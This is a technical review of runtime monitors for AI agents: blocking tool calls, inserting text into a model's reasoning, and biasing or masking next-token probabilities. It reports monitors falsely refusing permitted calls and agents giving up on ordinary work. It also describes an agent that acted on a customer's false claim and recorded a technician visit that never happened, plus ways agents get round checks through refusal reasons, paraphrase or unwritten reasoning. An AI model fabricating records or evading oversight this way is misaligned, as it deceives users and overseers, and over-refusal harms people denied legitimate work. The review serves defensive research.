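*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures what agents do after a block. In its simulated store, a persistent customer tries to talk an agent into breaking store policy, for example by sending a refund to an unapproved email address as a new gift card. If the attempt fails and a permitted alternative exists, the customer eventually asks for that. The agent succeeds only if it never uses a forbidden tool and leaves the store's database in the expected state. Matching episodes with honest customers test whether the agent can still do ordinary work.

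The experiments tested two monitors with six agents. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the proposed call, the database and earlier tool results. Policy-Guard is a language model that also reads the conversation, the written policy and a checklist. Both check only calls that would change something. When a monitor blocks a call, the agent receives a message that names the unmet rule and suggests a permitted next step.

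| | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Calls refused | 109 of 1,541 (7.1%) | 627 of 1,948 (32.2%) |
| Episodes with a refusal that still reached the safe state | 91.7% | 64.6% |
| Honest episodes with a refusal | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Honest episodes in which a permitted call never got approval | 0% | 8.1% |
| Success in honest episodes (92.7% with no monitor) | 95.6% | 85.9% |

Tool-Guard refused exactly one call in each of 109 episodes, and 100 of those episodes (91.7%) succeeded. Most would otherwise have failed, because a forbidden call counts as a failure whatever happens afterwards. But Hashemi Rad and colleagues did not test refusals without an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed. The setting also favoured recovery, since the rules came from the same policy the agents had been given and the attacker eventually cooperated.

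Blocking did little for agents that failed by leaving legitimate work undone, because stopping a bad call cannot make the agent produce a good one. Agents took a forbidden or unauthorised action in 17.3% of attack episodes with no monitor, 8.4% with Tool-Guard and 6.6% with Policy-Guard. They did nothing forbidden but failed to carry out the permitted alternative in another 22.0% of attack episodes with no monitor, 22.5% with Tool-Guard and 23.3% with Policy-Guard.

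Policy-Guard's low recovery rate came partly from refusing calls that were already correct. In honest episodes it refused permitted calls 322 times. It later approved 175 of them, after the agent had completed a missing step such as asking the customer to confirm. It never approved the other 147, which occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. More retries would hardly have helped, because the agent had nothing to fix. The refusals may not have caused all 100 failures, since total failures in honest episodes rose by only 83, from 91 with no monitor to 174.

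Such refusals also led agents to give up. In a longer version of the test, the customer completes an ordinary task before starting the attack. With Policy-Guard, Claude Opus 4.8 handed 19 conversations to a human before the attack began, compared with 1 without a monitor. For GPT-5.6-SOL, the number rose from 2 to 29.

Fixed rules cannot always replace a check by a model. Tool-Guard cannot read the conversation, so it would approve a password reset sent to a customer's registered email address even if the customer had just said they could no longer open that inbox. People also had to write its rules from the policy. Policy-Guard can catch this error, but it needs an extra model call for each proposed change.

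Training can make a model-based monitor less prone to false alarms. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard to check calls before they run. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it judged 88.3% of unsafe cases correctly but only 75.3% of safe ones. When they changed the training to give more weight to whichever kind of case the guard was judging less accurately, its accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe cases and fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones.

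With that modest change, guarded agents completed 90.7% of their tasks on AgentDojo instead of 85.3%, and 66.7% instead of 60.0% on AgentDyn, another test of attacks on agents. Attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each. StepGuard still reduced completion of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, from 70.9% with no guard to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues also note that deployers still need a policy for revising blocked actions.

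### Three responses to the delete command

In the disk example, the monitor could respond to the command that deletes the archive with a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a repaired call.

A monitor might block the call and return only "Call refused". The archive is safe, but the agent cannot tell whether it lacked permission, mistyped the path or went beyond its task. It might try again with administrator rights, move the archive to the bin, or conclude that it cannot delete anything. The monitor has to judge each new attempt correctly, and the cache may still be full when the retries run out.

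A monitor that gives a reason might return the message "This command was not run. The user asked only for the build cache to be cleared, and this folder is outside it. Clearing the cache is allowed." The message explains that the command was blocked because of its target and gives the agent a permitted next step. The agent then proposes a command to clear the cache, and the monitor checks that command too.

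The reason can also show the agent how to get past the check. In one TACT-Bench episode, an agent told a customer which steps had to be completed before it could send a replacement sofa. The customer then answered as though the steps were complete. The agent shipped the sofa and recorded a technician's finding, although no technician had visited. Similarly, the message "deleting the archive requires the user's approval" might prompt an agent to claim that it has approval. The monitor should check the user's own messages for the approval rather than rely on the agent's account.

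The monitor repairs the call by replacing the archive's path with the cache's path, and the application runs the new command. The agent doesn't have to revise the call or understand what was wrong with it. But the monitor needs the cache's correct path, and an error in its command could delete the wrong folder. The result returned to the agent should include the command that ran. Otherwise the agent may tell the user that the archive is gone, or notice that it is still there and try to delete it again.

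Repair makes most sense when the task allows only one correct value, as it does here if the cache has a known location. If the user had asked the agent to remove "old files we don't need", the monitor would have to guess which files those were, and a refusal with a reason would be safer. In ToolSafe, TACT-Bench and the guardrail experiments, the agent made the revision, so their recovery figures do not apply to calls that the monitor repairs.

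## Text inserted into the model's own reasoning

By the time a monitor blocks a delete command, the agent has decided to delete the archive. If the monitor can write into the agent's chain of thought, it can intervene earlier, while the agent is still deciding what to do.

The program that runs the model pauses generation partway through the reasoning, usually at the end of a sentence or line. It appends a sentence and lets the model continue. In the disk example, the agent may have just written "The archive is much bigger than the cache, and the files look old." The monitor adds "But the user never mentioned the archive, so I should ask first." The model processes the added tokens just as it does its own, and predicts its next word from both sentences.

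When a monitor inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning, the sentence appears where the model's own words normally go and has no separate role, such as system or user. The instruction hierarchy therefore gives the model no particular reason to discount it. A message in the conversation, by contrast, reaches the model as someone else's words, which it can dispute or rank below another instruction.

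### Thinking Intervention

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, describe the method as a function of the context x and the reasoning so far, r. At each step, the function either leaves r alone or replaces it with a new text r′. In the simplest version, the monitor watches for certain trigger strings and appends a prepared text v when the reasoning ends with one of them:

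r′ = [r, v]

The trigger can be the start or end of the reasoning, or a word such as "wait" that often signals a change of direction. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues inserted the text at the start, which makes the correction always-on because every chain of thought has a start.

They tested QwQ-32B and three Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. For IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with checkable instructions such as "do not use any commas", they rewrote each instruction as a first-person sentence beginning "I should ensure" and inserted it into the model's reasoning. This raised accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points over the plain prompt. But on R1-Qwen-32B, where the gain was largest, the inserted sentence beat a reminder in the prompt by only 1.9 points.

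The results were similar on SEP, which tests whether a model ignores instructions planted in the material it is working on. R1-Qwen-32B ignored 34.8% of them with the plain prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with an inserted sentence and 66.4% with both. The inserted sentence alone beat the reminder alone on two of the four models, tied on one and lost on QwQ-32B, by 31.4% to 36.2%. Using both worked best on every model, and adding the inserted sentence to either prompt changed performance on the main task by less than a point. The evidence is therefore stronger for adding this channel to a prompt than for replacing the prompt with it.

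The safety gains were larger. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, the R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Starting their reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered almost as many harmless requests as before, but the 7-billion-parameter model answered noticeably fewer. On SORRY-Bench, a broader set of harmful requests, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 87% when given both a safety prompt and the inserted sentence, nearly 20 points more than with the prompt alone.

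To explain the gains, Wu and colleagues examined the model's attention, the weight it gives to each earlier token when computing the next one. While reasoning, the model gave most weight to its earlier reasoning and little to the prompt. It gave an inserted sentence much more weight than it gave a reminder in the prompt. This fits the idea that text in a model's own reasoning influences it more than text in the prompt, but does not prove it, because a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. The inserted sentence was also closer to the text that followed, which may explain some of the extra attention.

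The sentence's position seems to matter more than its first-person voice. Addressing the model as "you" gave almost the same results on XSTest, but inserting the sentence in the middle or at the end of the reasoning worked less well. With a longer safety text, the model refused more harmful requests but also answered fewer harmless ones. Wu and colleagues also had a second model read the reasoning and revise it along the way, which is closer to a runtime monitor. In preliminary results, this sometimes worked better than the prepared sentence, but it requires running another model.

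### A retest, and a search for better openings

*ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) retested the "helpful, respectful, and honest" sentence and compared it with openings found by an automatic search. Each cell in the table gives, in order, the percentage of harmless XSTest requests answered, the percentage of harmful ones refused, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | No opening | Thinking Intervention | ThinkPilot |
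|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 100.0 / 45.0 / 89.2 | 34.5 / 85.6 / 79.6 | 98.0 / 67.5 / 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.0 / 62.5 / 93.0 | 62.5 / 81.9 / 46.4 | 91.5 / 82.5 / 92.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 100.0 / 55.0 / 92.0 | 95.0 / 75.6 / 89.4 | 100.0 / 97.5 / 93.2 |

In the retest, the sentence again made models refuse more harmful requests, but it had much worse side effects on the two smaller models. R1-Qwen-7B refused most harmless requests, and Qwen3-8B lost half its accuracy in mathematics, to which the sentence was irrelevant. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the unaltered R1 models refused far more harmful requests in Li and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues'.

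ThinkPilot starts with a few openings written by a language model and scores each on practice examples. It keeps the best ones, then has a language model combine them and write variants with more or less of a given kind of reasoning, such as planning or expressing uncertainty. It scores the new openings and repeats the cycle. Li and colleagues kept the final test examples out of the search.

The search works almost as well from poor openings as from good ones. On IFEval, R1-Qwen-32B scored 73.9% with a set of poor openings and 81.5% after the search improved them. When the search started from good openings, the model scored 81.8%. The kind of reasoning an opening encourages has a large effect on the score. On another test of instruction following, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% with no opening and 47.5% after the full search. When Li and colleagues restricted the search to kinds of reasoning that were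 rare in the best openings, the score fell to 30.6%.

These results suggest that much of the damage in the retest came from the wording, and that a developer can reduce it by testing alternatives. However, the search needs scored examples, and it produces an opening that stays the same regardless of how the reasoning develops. A developer could prepare sentences for common mistakes, but the monitor in the disk example would still need to write one about the archive at runtime.

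### Safety openings, periodic checks and reminders

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared three ways of making a model consider safety while it reasons.

The simplest insertion is a five-word opening, "Let's think about safety first", from *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). It goes at the start of every chain of thought and needs no detector.

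The periodic checks come from *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025). After every 32 tokens, the program prompts the model to judge whether the text so far is harmful. If the answer is yes, the program discards those 32 tokens and samples again. This method combines a self-check with resampling, and the question and answer do not stay in the reasoning.

The third method, from Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, adds a reminder when the model becomes unusually certain about its next word. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

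H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when almost all the probability is on one token. Kim and colleagues found that when models questioned a request's safety of their own accord, they tended to do so just after a point of low entropy. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is committing itself to a course, and insert the reminder there.

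Ri and colleagues tested all three on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered, then the percentage of harmless prompts it refused, so lower is better for both.

| Model | No method | Safety opening | Periodic checks | Low-entropy reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
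| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

No method lowered both error rates on any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly make models more inclined to refuse, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The benefit depends on the model. With the safety opening, the sum of the two error rates fell by 11 points on Qwen3 and 12 on Olmo, barely changed on GPT-OSS and rose by 18 on Phi-4. The prompts were deliberately hard. Most of the harmful ones were disguised and many of the harmless ones sounded dangerous, so over-refusal would probably be much lower on ordinary requests.

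Ri and colleagues also had to adapt the methods. They allowed at most four rounds of periodic checks per prompt. This limit may have left most of a long chain of thought unchecked, which could explain why Qwen3 did not change. In Phan and colleagues' tests, on models without a separate reasoning stage, the number of rounds mattered for some attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, one round cut one attack's success rate from 72.9% to 4.0%, but another attack still succeeded 92.3% of the time after one round and 70.7% after eight.

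Ri and colleagues did not measure task accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show whether periodic checks reduce it. Jeung and colleagues tested the safety opening on five R1-based models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's average score on three reasoning tests changed by between −2.8 and +0.4 points, while its average harm score fell by 14 to 27 points. Some scores on individual tests changed more. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 9.8 points on MATH-500 and gained 8.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Skipping the reasoning reduced harm further, but it cut the largest model's average accuracy from 74.9% to 55.2%.

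The wording of the opening also affects how well a model handles harmless requests. Jeung and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with different sentences. The version trained on "Let's think about safety first" scored 84.0% on MATH-500, while the one trained on "I think it's a harmful request" scored 47.6%, because it often stopped reasoning and refused to solve the problem. A monitor that raises false alarms should therefore insert a question or a neutral fact rather than a judgment that the request is harmful.

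### The same reminder in different places

Kim and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 7B to compare reminders placed in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. They gave the model harmful requests and measured safety as the share of its responses that a safety classifier classified as safe.

| Reminder | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
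| Always, in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always, in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always, in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| At low entropy, in the reasoning | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

An always-on reminder improved safety more when placed in the model's reasoning than in the prompt, and it reduced accuracy much less. Inserting it into the reasoning only at low entropy gave a smaller safety gain but avoided most of the loss in mathematics accuracy. This version lowered GPQA accuracy from 39.9% to 37.4%. The comparison is good evidence for the reasoning channel, but it covers only one small model and does not include a message sent partway through a conversation.

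Low entropy is a weak sign of a harmful step, because a model can be just as certain about a correct one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the reminder doing little harm when the request is safe. A monitor that recognises the mistake itself could intervene less often and insert a more specific sentence.

Kim and colleagues also found that responses were safe 68% of the time when the model wrote its own reminder for each request, compared with 90% with the prepared reminders. The model's reminders tended to be ambiguous, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the influence of the harmful request. A correction in the model's own style is therefore not necessarily better.

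### When the written reasoning does not decide the answer

An inserted sentence works as intended only under three conditions, each open to doubt: the written reasoning affects the answer, the model continues from the sentence, and the monitor can access the text.

Ri and colleagues found that models often settle whether to refuse before they write any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first reasoning token, and it predicted refusal or compliance with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88%, where chance is 50%. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled eight answers from each point. The eight answers already mostly agreed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

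A model's written reasoning can look more open-minded than the model is. Between 71 and 92% of the reasoning's swings between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The few that did nearly always moved the answer in the direction they expressed.

If the model decides early whether to comply, that would explain why late insertions work less well. Jeung and colleagues found that, on two models, harm scores were 18 to 30 points higher when a safety sentence came at the end of the reasoning than when it came at the start. This is a problem for a runtime monitor, which usually has to wait for the model to write something wrong. But results about refusing or complying may not apply to an agent's decisions. An agent learns new facts as it works, and a correction such as "the user never mentioned the archive" is more specific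 than a general appeal to safety.

Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several changes that make oversight more difficult. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

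A November 2026 study by OpenAI linked this ability to improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If that link holds, the ability will probably keep growing as the underlying models improve, however developers change the reasoning style afterwards.

These findings do not show that a model's written reasoning is only for show, because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use writing when it has the chance. An inserted sentence can also be useful even if the model's own sentences have little effect, since it is still part of the context. The safety opening changed the behaviour of models whose decisions Ri and colleagues could predict from the first token. But if the model's own sentences have little effect, the monitor has less information about what it is correcting, and it might respond to the written argument while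 the agent acts on a different one.

Models do not always follow the inserted sentence. In Li and colleagues' tests on R1-Qwen-7B, openings meant to increase or reduce planning worked more than 80% of the time, but those meant to change how the model handles uncertainty worked about 50 to 70% of the time. The model may also detect that it did not generate the sentence, or give it less weight than one it sampled itself.

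The most immediate obstacle is that leading providers hide the reasoning text and do not let outside developers write in it. Wu and colleagues warn that opening this channel to the public would also help attackers. Jeung and colleagues tested such an attack, which begins the reasoning with a promise to give the user clear instructions. It succeeded 26% of the time against an unprotected R1-Qwen-7B. A developer who runs an open model can keep the channel private by letting only the monitor, not the user, write in the model's turn.

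## Changing the probabilities of the next token

A monitor with access to the logits can directly change the probabilities of the next token, whereas inserting a sentence does not determine what the model writes next.

If a token v has the logit z(v), the softmax function gives it the probability

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Adding a bias b to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds, P/(1 − P), by e^b. A bias of 1 makes the odds 2.7 times as high, and a bias of −2 cuts them to about a seventh.

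Suppose the agent in the disk example is about to write the first word of its next step, and the only possible words are "delete", "archive" (compress the old files) and "ask", with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Bias | "delete" | "archive" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| −2 on "delete" | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| −2 on "delete", +2 on "ask" | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The penalty makes "delete" less likely, but most of the probability it frees goes to "archive", because a bias on one token leaves the ratios between the others unchanged. The agent will now most likely compress files that the user never mentioned. To make the agent ask first, the monitor has to identify asking as the right step and raise the probability of that token too.

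### From a fixed bias to a grammar

The simplest method adds the same biases to the logits at every step. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned one bias for each token in the vocabulary from a model's sample answers and their scores. The biases raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. A second set of biases, trained to shorten answers, cut their average length from 941 tokens to 864. Both sets of biases mostly affected formatting, wordiness and when the model stopped.

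A fixed bias cannot express a conditional rule. The disk example needs such a rule, because "delete" is the right word for the cache but not for the archive. A monitor can supply part of the condition by applying the bias only after an alarm, but it then has to determine when to remove the bias.

A hard mask sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts this with prompts and biases, which only make a continuation less likely. However, masks apply to tokens, which do not correspond one-to-one with words. *GRID* (2026) notes that a vocabulary can contain several tokens with the same spelling, so a mask that misses one of them leaves the word available.

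Masks can also remove too much. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" to block this word also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Paech and colleagues used a bias of −100 to suppress overused phrases in Gemma-3-12B's fiction. With 8,000 banned patterns, the writing became repetitive and incoherent, and scored 28 out of 100, compared with 68 for the unaltered model. Waiting for a whole phrase to appear and then backtracking avoided this damage, but reduced the model's output speed by 69 to 96%.

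A grammar constraint computes a new mask at every step. A program called a parser tracks what the model has written and permits only tokens that could lead to a valid result. If the grammar describes a JSON object (a common format for tool calls), the first token must open a brace, and a field name must follow. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any output the model finishes under such a mask fits the grammar. The proof does not cover whether the model will finish or whether the content is correct.

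### How a mask distorts the choice

A grammar constraint can change which valid output a model is most likely to produce. Suppose the grammar allows only two commands, "clear cache" and "ask user". Without the constraint, the model starts with "clear" 80% of the time and "ask" 20% of the time. After "clear" it writes "archive" 90% of the time and "cache" 10% of the time, and after "ask" it always writes "user". It therefore writes "ask user" 20% of the time and "clear cache" 8% of the time. The constraint blocks "archive", so "cache" always follows "clear", and the model writes "clear cache" 80% of the time.

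With the mask, the agent writes "clear cache" 80% of the time. Both first words are allowed, so the mask does nothing until the agent has written "clear", and then it forces "cache". *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) traces this kind of distortion to the same cause, that each step ignores how likely the model is to produce a valid continuation. The forced command happens to suit the user here, but the mask would have forced any other word if that were the only one permitted.

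*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) measures the distortion that a mask causes at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. The distortion is zero when the model was certain to choose a permitted token anyway, and 4.6 when permitted tokens had only a 1% chance. It adds up over the output. In one example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object containing the answer. Under the mask, it returns 27, the value of 2x − 1. When it first writes a draft without constraints, it returns the correct answer, 14.

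Reddy and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on MATH-500 to separate the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points. Enforcing the format with a mask lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 28 points. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.8% with the description and to 47.6% with the mask.

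When the largest model wrote an unconstrained draft first, its score under the mask rose to 58.6%. A draft makes the required format more probable, but it also lets the model work through the problem, so the improvement does not show how much of the drop in score came from distorted probabilities. Either way, a monitor should let an agent finish reasoning before constraining the tool call.

### Estimating where a token will lead

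An ideal correction would look ahead. Cohen and colleagues show that it multiplies each token's probability by a factor Z(v):

P*(v) ∝ P(v) · Z(v), with Z(v) = E[exp(r/τ)].

Here r is the score of the finished output, and E is the average over everything the model might write after choosing v. The constant τ sets the strength of the correction, and a smaller τ favours high-scoring outputs more strongly. Multiplying a probability by Z(v) is the same as adding log Z(v) to the logit.

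If an output is either acceptable or not, Z(v) can be the chance that the model reaches an acceptable one. In the example with two commands, that chance is 0.1 after "clear" and 1 after "ask". The products are 0.08 and 0.2, and these restore the agent's original preference between the valid commands. Computing Z exactly is impractical for a real model because Z depends on every possible continuation.

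More elaborate methods estimate which tokens will lead to a good result. GeDi, an early example, used a small language model trained on labelled text to judge how likely each next token was to belong to the desired class. Later methods use a reward model, which scores text by how desirable it is. DExperts, another early method, compared two auxiliary models:

z′ = z + a(z_good − z_bad)

The safe auxiliary model has learned from desirable text and the unsafe one from undesirable text, and the coefficient a sets the strength of the correction. If the unsafe model gives "delete" a logit of 3, the safe one gives it 1 and a is 1, the agent's logit for "delete" falls by 2, as in the second row of the first table. Unlike the bias in that row, this one changes with the context. It can lower the logit for "delete" when the agent is discussing the archive and leave it unchanged when the agent is discussing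 the cache, provided the two auxiliary models have learned that distinction. Running both models at every step adds computation.

### Word statistics in place of a second model

An and colleagues avoid auxiliary models in their method, SWAI, by counting words. They take a collection of labelled text, such as news articles rewritten for three reading levels, and give each token a score for the target label:

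score(v) = (log-odds of v in the target text − log-odds of v in the other text) / standard error

A token that is much more common in the target text gets a high score. Dividing by the standard error stops rare tokens from getting extreme scores on little evidence. During generation, SWAI chooses only from the 100 tokens with the highest logits, so it doesn't boost tokens that are implausible under the model. It adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores, which makes each of them about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest.

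An and colleagues tested reading level and politeness, each with three target classes, and GPT-4o judged which class each text belonged to.

| Task and Llama model | Accuracy, prompting | Accuracy, SWAI | Perplexity, prompting | Perplexity, SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% | 18.6 | 25.9 |
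| Politeness, 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% | 38.8 | 31.9 |

The gains in accuracy are large. Perplexity fell in three of the four comparisons but rose by about 40% in the fourth, when the larger model adjusted its politeness.

With the larger model, accuracy on reading level rose from 64.7% at a bias of 1.0 to a peak of 84.5% at 1.5, then declined at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to the bias overriding the model's estimate of which tokens fit the context. A monitor that responds to a serious alarm by increasing the bias could therefore produce less of the intended behaviour.

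The reading level of the text clearly depends on the scores themselves. When An and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens, accuracy on reading level dropped by 28 to 46 points. When they aimed for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Three human annotators also recognised the intended reading level in 63 to 78% of the texts, depending on the level.

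The comparison with prompting is much weaker evidence. Neither model was instruction-tuned, and their accuracy when prompted for a reading level was close to the one in three expected by chance. An instruction-tuned model might do far better with a prompt alone. The results show that a small bias can change a text's style, but not that it would work better than a reminder given to the kind of model that runs an agent.

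### A response that grows with the risk

SWAI applies its bias at every step. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) describes a controller that intervenes only when the output seems to be going wrong, and more strongly as the risk rises. The developer specifies the required structure of the output in stages, such as an opening brace, a field name and a value. At each token, the controller computes two risk scores, one from rules and one from a small classifier, and acts on the higher.

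At low risk, the monitor does not intervene. As the risk rises, it first adds a bias towards valid tokens, then lowers the temperature, then masks invalid tokens. At the highest level, it removes the last few tokens and resumes generation with a stronger bias and a strict mask. It relaxes these controls while the model fills in a value, because Cruz found that intervening there corrupted the content.

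Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, so lowering it favours whichever token is already ahead. In the disk example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "delete" from 0.67 to 0.87. Lowering the temperature can make a model that mostly gets the format right more consistent, but it would also make a confident mistake more likely.

Cruz tested the controller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retries. The share of valid JSON outputs rose from 56.7% to 76.7%. The share of successful tool calls rose from 20.6% to 58.3%, although the paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 28.3%. The results varied widely by tool:

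| Tool | No controller | ATLAS-RTC |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.0% | 96.7% |
| Database query | 45.0% | 78.3% |
| Send email | 16.7% | 0.0% |

Many of the original failures were trivial, such as starting with "Sure" before the JSON, and the controller prevented many of them. The email calls mostly failed because they lacked a required field, and the controller could not supply the missing content. It also increased the time these calls took from 1.5 to 3.4 seconds.

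Cruz compared the controller only with unaltered generation. A plain grammar constraint would have ruled out "Sure" from the first token, so the experiment does not show that the graduated response is better than a mask. The experiment also tested only the structure of the output, and Cruz leaves detecting errors in meaning to future work.

### Suppressing a rejected attempt

*Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) combines probability changes with a monitor that judges content. The model writes one unit at a time, such as a sentence or a step in a derivation. If the unit's uncertainty score is above a threshold, a second model checks it. If the second model rejects the unit, its feedback goes into the prompt and the first model tries again.

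During the second attempt, Once-More also lowers the probability of the tokens that the model chose the first time and redistributes the difference among the alternatives. If it halved the probability of "delete" in the disk example, the new probabilities would be about 0.33 for "delete", 0.49 for "archive" and 0.18 for "ask". This makes the agent less likely to repeat itself, but the feedback still has to explain why compressing the files would also be wrong. If the checker rejects the second attempt, the system rolls back further.

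Gao and colleagues tested each part separately on Qwen3-14B, using problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA.

| Correction | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 48.0% |
| Suppression only | 30.3% | 48.4% |
| Feedback only | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Both | 36.7% | 55.6% |

Feedback helped more than suppression on both tests, and combining them helped most. The AIME differences are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On GPQA, suppression did almost nothing alone but added 4.1 points when combined with feedback. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that feedback identifies the error and suppression stops the model from repeating it.

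The quality of the checker also made a large difference. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 20.3% on a reasoning test without correction, 33.0% when it checked its own work and 41.0% when the 14-billion-parameter model checked it.

Gao and colleagues intend the uncertainty score to be high when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. But the formula printed in the paper gives 5 when the top five tokens are equally likely, and about 40 when one token has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each. If their code follows this formula, Once-More checks and suppresses the model's most confident choices. The accuracy figures would still be valid, but the explanation for them would need to change.

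### The same meaning in other words

Masking a token guarantees that it will not appear, but the model can still express the same meaning with other tokens. If the monitor masks "delete" and the shell command "rm", the agent can still move the archive to the bin, overwrite it, or write a short Python script that removes it. The agent may do this without trying to evade the monitor, because its reasoning still favours getting rid of the archive and the mask has removed only the most obvious way of doing so.

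The party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using any of the related words listed on a card, gives a direct test. In *"Don't Say It!"*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play it in Italian with 194 cards. They compared telling the model which words to avoid with two ways of masking those words. One masked a fixed list of tokens throughout. The other went back and blocked a forbidden word after the model had written it. The table shows how often descriptions followed the rules.

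| Model | No constraint | Prompt | Fixed mask | Block after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Masking beat prompting on both models, but with reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules 97.4% of the time when prompted and only 92.3% with the fixed mask. In almost all the remaining failures under masking, the model used the word it was supposed to be describing, which nobody had put on the list or told it to avoid.

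The models could still convey the idea when the words were masked. Human players guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under masks, compared with 23.4% of those written from a prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that masks pushed the models towards precise paraphrases, while prompts made them overly cautious. Paraphrasing is the aim of Taboo, so these models were not working around a safety measure. But if a monitor masked the words for a harmful idea, a model could probably still convey it.

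A longer list does not solve the problem, because it also blocks harmless words. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The fixed mask treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden too, and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the word for "width". Word statistics have a similar weakness. SWAI's highest-scoring tokens for toxic text include "her", "woman" and "black" as well as obscenities, so a monitor that penalised all of these tokens would make it harder for the model to write about women or Black people.

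### When a list of permitted tokens is enough

Masks work best when a developer can specify every acceptable output, as with valid JSON. The providers of leading models already offer grammar constraints through their APIs, which give outside developers some control over token probabilities even where they cannot set biases for individual tokens.

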